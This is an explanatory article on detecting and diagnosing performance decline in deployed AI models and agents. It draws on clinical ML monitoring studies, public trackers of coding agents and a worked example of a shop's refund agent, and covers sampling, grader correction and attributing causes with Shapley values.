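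*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows why an alarm isn't proof of harm. The researchers altered a chest X-ray model's internal description of each image in ways that its final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor of the internal description raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers distorted the images in 30 ways, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average change in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much the predictions had worsened. The models had failed the researchers' minimum standard for accuracy on these images, so the experiment is better evidence about monitors than about clinical safety.

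The shop should watch the refund agent's inputs, including the mix of requests, the length of messages and the number of tool errors. Useful outputs to watch are the share of refund requests it approves, the number of steps it takes and how often it hands a case to a person. None of these measures needs a grader, so the shop can check them daily. After an alarm, the shop should grade a fresh sample of runs before it repairs anything.

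But these checks can miss a change in which answers are correct. If the refund window changes and the agent keeps applying the old one, every measurement can stay steady while many of its decisions are wrong.

### Late outcomes and staff who step in

Levy and colleagues had to wait 28 days to learn whether each patient had survived. Such a wait adds to the detection delay. If the shop relies on customers' complaints and gives each customer 30 days to complain, a CUSUM that needs four days' worth of runs will raise its alarm after about 34 days.

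Failures also tend to be recorded sooner than successes. A customer can complain on day 2, but the shop can count a run as a success only on day 30, if the customer hasn't complained. If the shop calculates its success rate from the cases settled so far, the most recent weeks will always look worse than they are. It can avoid this by comparing runs at the same age, for example by counting complaints within seven days of each run. That gives an earlier warning, but it misses customers who take longer to notice a mistake.

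Monitoring is also harder when staff act on the system's warnings, because a warning that prevents an event looks like a false one. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) shows that a monitor that does not account for this can raise false alarms or miss a real decline in performance.

One remedy is to monitor only the patients whom staff left untreated. These patients are mostly low-risk, so the overall accuracy of predictions for them is misleading. Feng and colleagues show in a 2022 paper that comparing outcomes with predictions at each level of risk can still work if staff base their decisions only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if the bias from any unrecorded facts they use stays constant over time.

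Even then, heavy reliance on the model slows detection. In one simulation, staff treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the change was concentrated among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later because few of those patients remained in the data. In the worst case, staff began to rely on an unrecorded fact just as the model got worse, and the power to detect the decline dropped by 30%. This might happen when a clinician senses that a model has become unreliable, though the researchers consider this exact timing unlikely.

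A shop that uses an agent to decide refunds can save each decision the agent proposes before an employee corrects it. Someone can then grade the proposal, whether or not an employee changed it. If the shop grades only the runs that employees didn't correct or take over, the agent will seem to improve whenever employees take over more of the hard cases.

### What medical regulators expect

The good practice principles for machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Health Canada issued in 2021 include monitoring. Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper had six authors, four of whom worked at the FDA, but the paper does not set agency requirements.

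In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for monitoring after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often manual and sporadic, and want to replace it with formal statistical tests, using separate ones for changes in the data and for declines in performance. The experiments with X-rays support that separation. Subasri and colleagues noted in 2025 that the rules didn't clearly define what may change in systems that keep learning after authorization. All this work concerns medical products, so a shop with a refund agent would be adopting these practices voluntarily.

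### Grading an agent's runs

A hospital model has one outcome per patient, such as death within 30 days. The shop has to build its own from several signals:

| Signal | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software compares the refund paid with the policy | Immediately | Misses a misleading or rude message |
| Another model grades the run | Within minutes | The grader can be wrong or can change |
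| An employee grades the run | Within days | Too expensive for every run |
| The customer complains or writes again | Within weeks | Many customers never do |

The employee's grade is usually the best standard, but the shop still has to choose which runs to grade. Kore and colleagues warn against using a sample that stays the same while the population changes. Suppose the shop grades 90 easy requests and 10 hard ones every week, the mix it had in March. The agent succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, so it scores 91.5%. If half of all requests are now hard, the true success rate is 77.5%, but the weekly sample still gives 91.5%. Sampling runs at random from the whole week's traffic avoids this error. The shop may deliberately grade more of a rare type, such as large refunds, as long as it weights the results by each type's current share of requests.

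A model can grade all the runs, and employees can correct for its mistakes. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) builds on a method that combines many machine grades with a few expert ones and still gives valid margins of error. In its simplest form,

estimated success = (model's average grade on all runs) + (average of human grade − model grade, on runs that both graded)

Suppose a model grades 5,000 runs and passes 86% of them, and employees grade a random sample of 200 of the same runs. In that sample, the model passed 14 runs that the employees failed and failed four that they passed, so its pass rate was too high by 10 runs in 200, or five points. Subtracting five points from 86% gives an estimate of 81%. The standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 from the 200 human grades alone. The shop would need about 350 human grades to match that precision without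 the model.

This also protects the shop against a change in the grading model. If the grading model becomes more lenient in June, the correction grows to match, provided that employees grade a new random sample that month. If the shop reused March's correction, the agent's score would rise even if its work had not improved. The shop should still pin the grading model's version and save its prompt, because a less accurate grader widens the margin.

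The formula does not correct for errors in the employees' grading. To check for these, the shop can have the employees regrade old transcripts, or add replies of known quality to their weekly pile. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used the second approach for code written by AI. Software maintainers reviewed changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and the researchers adjusted the results based on how the maintainers judged the projects' own reference solutions.

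In an invented example, employees pass 64% of the agent's replies in March and 56% in June. Over the same months, their pass rate for replies known to be good falls from 80% to 70%. Dividing the agent's pass rate by the rate for known good replies gives 80% in both months, so stricter grading can explain the whole fall. This adjustment assumes that employees are as likely to reject the agent's good replies as the known good ones. The assumption is less likely to hold if the agent writes in a style that some employees dislike.

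### Public trackers of coding agents

Outsiders have also tried to monitor commercial coding agents. Marginlab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of software engineering tasks. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab's aim of detecting statistically significant declines and its policy of always using the latest release of Claude Code with the best available model. The score therefore depends on both the harness and the model, which suits users who want to know whether the product has got worse. But they can't tell from the score which part is responsible, and each new model interrupts the series.

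With 50 tasks a day and a success rate near 50%, a day's score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The margin falls to about five points over a week (350 runs) and to under three over four weeks (1,400 runs). The tracker would need 58 days of results on each side of a change to reliably detect a fall from 80% to 77%. In April 2026, word limits lowered Claude Code's score by 3% on one of Anthropic's evaluations, but they lasted four days, or 200 runs at this pace.

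These margins are calculated as if every task were newly sampled. A tracker that repeats the same tasks can have smaller margins, because differences in difficulty no longer add noise. Suppose an agent always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 15, and solves the other 15 half the time. Its daily score then has a margin of about eight points instead of 14. The 35 predictable tasks add little information about small changes, so running the uncertain ones several times would be more informative.

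The tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, often because hidden tests check for details missing from the instructions. If no agent can pass the broken tasks, a ten-point fall in the pass rate on the other tasks lowers the overall pass rate by only seven points, and detecting that smaller fall takes about twice as many runs.

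A second tracker, *Did They Nerf Claude?*, tests Claude models through Claude Code twice a day on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. Short questions like these would probably miss many faults that matter to an agent, such as the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning in sessions left idle for an hour.

The site's owner has removed 27 rows from its history. Six came from early runs with 200 questions instead of 50. The other 21 came from runs where some answers were incomplete because of a subscription's usage limit or partial backend failures. Removing these 21 makes sense for measuring the quality of finished answers. But backend failures are part of the service customers get, and the cleaned chart would not show an increase in them.

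## Telling the causes apart when several act at once

A score can fall for several reasons at once, and the score alone doesn't show which. In the same month, the refund shop's courier could rename a field, its customers could start asking about tax invoices, and its provider could change the model. Each test described so far is designed to detect one cause. The shop can often separate overlapping causes by running the tests side by side and changing only one thing in each comparison.

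The following design is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody seems to have tested the whole design on a deployed agent.

### One baseline and six measurements

At launch in March, the shop saves a fixed task set with known answers, the tool results the agent received, a copy of the memory store and some long recorded runs. In June it takes six measurements:

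1. It sends saved prompts straight to the provider's endpoint and compares the answers with those from March.
2. It runs the fixed task set with March's tool results and March's memory, starting each task in a fresh context. Only the served model and the harness are current. This run is the baseline.
3. It repeats the baseline with live tools.
4. It repeats the baseline at several depths, by placing each task at the end of recorded runs of 5, 50 and 100 steps.
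5. It repeats the baseline with the current memory store.
6. It compares success on live traffic with the rate that March's results predict for June's task mix.

The shop should do all the runs of the fixed set on the same day. It also needs software that can keep part of a run unchanged. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that runs new code at chosen points of a recorded run and takes everything else from the record. The tool checks how many times the new code calls each recorded part, since a different number of calls means the record no longer fits.

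Ordinary software should grade the fixed set, so that a stricter grader can't lower the score. For live traffic, the shop can check its graders by having them regrade old transcripts. *Who Drifted* (2026) automates this check. The current grading model keeps rescoring a small set that people have already graded, and any change in those scores counts as a change in the grader. The method correctly handled two real changes to a grading model, a silent version update and a stricter prompt. It is weaker when the grader's standards change on only one topic.

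If each cause acts alone, the measurements should move as follows:

| Cause | Endpoint test | Baseline since March | Live tools against baseline | Greater depth against baseline | Current memory against baseline | Live traffic, adjusted for task mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider changes the served model | Changes | Often falls | Same | May get worse | Same | Often falls |
| Harness changes | Same | Often falls | Same | May get worse | Same | Often falls |
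| Tools, data or rules change | Same | Same | Falls | Same | Same | Falls |
| Memory decays | Same | Same | Same | Same | Falls | Falls |
| Runs get longer | Same | Same | Same | As poor as in March | Same | Falls |
| Customers bring harder kinds of task | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same, though the raw rate falls |
| Graders get stricter | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Falls, as do regraded old transcripts |

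Only the endpoint test separates a change in the served model from a change in the harness. A shop that has kept its March harness can confirm the result by running the baseline with that harness. To detect a changed rule, the shop also has to update the answer key for the runs with live tools.

"Same" in the table means no difference larger than chance, and a small number of runs can hide a real one.

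### A fall of 18 points

In this invented case, the live success rate falls from 82% in March to 64% in June. The share of hard requests rises from 20% to 50%, as in the earlier example. Applying March's success rate for each type of request to June's mix gives 70%, so the new mix accounts for 12 of the 18 points.

To explain the other six points, the shop weights its fixed task set to match June's mix. With that weighting, the agent scored 70% in March. In June it scores 70% with the recorded tool results and 64% with live tools, so changes in the tools account for six points. The endpoint, depth, memory and grading checks show no change. Together with the twelve points already explained, the six from the tools account for the full 18-point drop.

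Real results won't add up this exactly. With 1,000 runs in each condition, the six-point difference has a standard error of about two points, so an unexplained remainder of two or three points is no reason to look for another cause, but a remainder of ten is. Even when the measured effects add up to the total, the shop could have missed a harmful change and a helpful one that cancel out.

The weighting matters because a fault can hurt some requests more than others. Suppose the courier's new tracking service lowers success on easy requests from 90% to 88%, and on hard ones from 50% to 40%. The overall rates are then:

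| | March tools | June tools |
|---|---|---|
| March task mix | 82% | 78.4% |
| June task mix | 70% | 64% |

A fixed set that kept March's mix would show that the tools caused a loss of only 3.6 points. That would leave 2.4 points unexplained, and the shop might look for a cause that doesn't exist.

The loss at June's mix is also the one that matters for repairs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, call this the repair gain:

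repair gain of part j = success with everything current except j, which is restored − success with everything current

Researchers added five faults to twelve weeks of real data from a music streaming service, then estimated how much repairing each fault would improve a model that predicts which users will cancel. In week 6, a fault that lost many users' profiles did little harm, while a wrong mapping of payment methods did the most. In week 9, correcting the units of money would have helped most. An estimate that ignored how the users had changed put the gain from that repair slightly below zero, so engineers who relied on it would not have fixed the most harmful fault.

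The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when cancellations nearly doubled. This decline was present even without the added faults. A set of tests can attribute a decline only to the causes it includes.

### When one cause makes another worse

In the tracking example, the two causes interact only mildly. A new model that loses its instructions sooner could do little harm in short runs and a lot in long ones. Suppose the provider changes the model just as the shop's runs get longer, with these invented success rates:

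| | Short runs, as in March | Long runs, as in June |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 90% | 84% |
| June model | 88% | 70% |

An agent's success rate fell by 20 points between March and June, when its model was replaced and its runs became longer. Adding only the new model to the March setup lowers success by two points, and adding only the longer runs lowers it by six, for a total of eight. Restoring only the old model to the June setup raises success by 14 points, and restoring only the short runs raises it by 18, for a total of 32. Both sets of measurements are correct, but neither adds up to 20 because 12 of the lost points are lost only when both changes are present.

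A full grid of swaps, like this table, reveals the problem because it includes every combination. To divide the 20 points between the two causes, the shop can average each cause's effect over both possible orders of the changes. The new model lowers the score by two points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, or eight on average. The longer runs lower it by six points if they come first and 18 if they come second, or 12 on average, so the two averages add up to the full 20.

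These averages are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. For n parts, the share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the change in success when only the parts in S have their June versions. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With two causes, this calculation is the same as the formula that separates task mix from success within each type. In the tracking example, it assigns 13.2 points to the mix and 4.8 to the tools.

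Shapley values add up to the total change, and a part that hasn't changed gets zero. They are useful for reporting what went wrong, but they don't show how much each repair would recover. The longer runs have a share of 12 points, yet splitting long jobs into short runs would recover 18 of the 20 points lost. Going back to the March model would then recover only the other two.

Swaps also can't reveal a problem that already existed in March, because they only compare March with June, so the cause they reveal may not be the best thing to fix. Agent A, for example, did worse as its runs got longer because its late steps had always been weaker than its early ones. Every swap would show the longer runs as the cause. But the shop can't make its customers' problems shorter, and the agent wouldn't have declined if it had done as well late in a run as early on.

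### How often parts interact

Each added part doubles the number of combinations in a full grid, from four with two parts to 64 with six, so it matters whether interactions are common enough to justify testing every combination.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On questions that require facts from several documents, adding self-reflection to tool use lowered a small Llama model's score from 0.284 to 0.212. The same addition raised the score of a Llama model almost nine times the size from 0.369 to 0.441. A team that changed its model and harness together could therefore misjudge the effect of the harness change if it tested that change only on the old model.

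But for the small model, adding up the separate effects of the five components explained about 92% of the variation between combinations. That figure overstates how well addition works, because tool use raised the average score from 0.043 to 0.204, far more than any other component did. The larger model's scores also come from a single run of 100 questions. Still, swapping one component at a time seems a reasonable start, and the shop can test combinations when the separate effects don't add up to the total change.

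In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also ran a full grid. They replaced the model behind four modules of an agent in all 16 combinations and calculated Shapley values. Both studies measured what each part contributes to an agent, not how an agent declines, but the procedure for measuring decline is the same.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, a change of model could damage rewritten summaries but not word-for-word records. A team whose agent rewrites its own memory should therefore test a new model together with that memory.

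### Dividing the blame without rerunning the past

A hospital can't treat this year's patients under last year's conditions, so researchers have to estimate most cells of the grid. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) did this for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, which they trained on patients from the US Midwest and tested on patients from the South. To estimate the missing combinations, they gave more weight to Midwestern patients who resembled the Southern ones in a chosen respect, such as age.

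The model's error, measured as the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, was 0.0366 higher in the South. Differences in age accounted for 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%. The researchers had deliberately removed many older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age should matter. Adding older patients back to the training data cut the drop in performance by 36.6%.

The method requires knowing which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same fall in performance has two correct explanations, depending on whether x causes y or y causes x, and data alone generally can't show which way the causation runs. The refund shop can restore March's tool results and run the agent again, so it doesn't have to infer what would have happened.

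It can't do this for everything. If the provider has retired the March model, the shop can't run that model on June's longer tasks, but it can use its March scores at several depths to fill in the row. It also can't measure March's success on requests that nobody made in March. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with such gaps by comparing old and new outcomes only for cases that are common in both periods or places. They split a drop in performance into three parts:

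- familiar cases that were always hard have become more common
- the right answers have changed for cases common to both
- the model does badly on cases that used to be rare or absent

Their example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs, which was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. They concede that the boundary between hard familiar cases and new ones is somewhat arbitrary, so the shop shouldn't read much into how a loss in performance is split between them.

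Later clinical work tries to identify which inputs account for a drop in accuracy. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It was 70% accurate for patients in general and 53% accurate for those with heart failure, mainly because the patients were different. Nearly every input's average differed significantly between the two groups, so a check for changed inputs would have flagged almost all of them. The researchers' method singled out two diagnoses, both related to drug use or mental health.

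A fault in the records can look like a change in the patients. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a similar model from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. One input, the number of emergency visits, was the leading explanation for both the effect of different patients and the effect of different outcomes. This suggested that the input's definition had changed, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. Once they corrected this, the difference in patients no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any subgroup.

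Mistaking one source for the other can be worse than assuming that nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues simulated a fault that set the listening activity of half the users to zero. A method that treated this as a real change in behaviour misjudged the model's accuracy by 0.16 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of 0.09. The shop could make the same mistake if it sorted requests by order value and the order database began returning zeros, because the broken tool would look like a change in the mix of tasks. Sorting requests by the customer's message avoids this.

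### A check against the faults of spring 2026

The three Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 offer a check on the design, though an easy one, because Anthropic has already published the causes. The table gives the results that a team using Claude Code with an affected model and the default settings could have expected:

| Measurement | Lower default effort | Repeated deletion of reasoning | Word limits |
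|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint test through the API | Same | Same | Same |
| Fixed set through Claude Code, fresh sessions | Small fall | Same | Small fall |
| Fixed set through Claude Code, sessions resumed after more than an hour | Small fall | Probably a larger fall | Small fall |

An endpoint test would have shown no change. That result, together with a drop in scores on the fixed set, would have correctly identified the harness as the cause, but only if the team had run the fixed set through Claude Code itself.

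The six measurements would have missed the deletion bug. Placing a task at the end of a 100-step recording makes the context long, but the bug was triggered by an idle hour. The design therefore needs another condition in which the agent does half of a task, waits for more than an hour and then finishes it. The second half has to last several turns because the agent lost more of its reasoning with each turn. More generally, the fixed set should cover every state that real sessions get into, including sessions that were resumed, summarized or handed over from another agent. The shop can find these states in its logs.

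From March 26 to April 7, the lower effort and the deletion bug overlapped. A team could have separated their effects by testing default and high effort in both fresh and resumed sessions. It controlled both factors and wouldn't have needed to know anything about Anthropic's code.

The small falls are a harder problem. The word limits lasted only four days, and few customers could have done enough runs in that time to detect their effect. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the complaints with its own evaluations at first, partly because an experiment with message queues was running only on its internal servers, so its staff weren't testing quite the same system that customers were using. It has since promised that more staff will use the exact public version. It will also test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and keep removing lines to measure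 the effect of each, which amounts to swapping one part at a time.

### What to run first

Runs of the fixed set are the main expense. Reliably detecting a fall from 70% to 64% takes about 960 runs in each condition. If each run cost $0.20, an invented price, the baseline and three comparisons (live tools, current memory and one greater depth) would cost about $770. Testing all 64 combinations of six parts would cost more than $12,000.

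The shop can reduce this by using the same tasks in every condition. It can also use a sequential test, which stops early when the result is clear and typically needs about half as many runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) criticizes an existing tool for repeated agent runs because it lacks such a test. The shop doesn't need to run the comparisons every day. As *DriftGuard* (2026) points out, methods that find the cause of a failure by replaying it work after the event, so an alarm that takes little compute can trigger them.

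The shop should first save the March material, which it can't recreate later. This includes the endpoint's answers, the tool results, the memory store, the harness, the graded transcripts and the scores at several depths. The next priority is to grade a random sample of live traffic and sort it by type, which measures the service customers get and can reveal a change in task mix without extra runs. A daily endpoint test costs very little and is worth adding for any rented model.

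After an alarm, the comparison between recorded and live tools is usually the best place to start. It includes the baseline, so it also tests the model and the harness. An agent with no memory store doesn't need the memory comparison, and one whose runs rarely exceed ten steps can skip the tests at greater depths. The memory comparison and the deeper tests should both come early for a coding agent that works for hours and keeps notes.

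Repairing a suspected cause also tests how much of the decline it explains. If the shop expects to recover six points by adapting its agent to the courier's new tracking service, it should make that change alone and grade the following weeks' requests at the same task mix. If it recovers only one point, either the tools were not the main cause or the repair didn't work. Running the fixed set again with live tools will show which.
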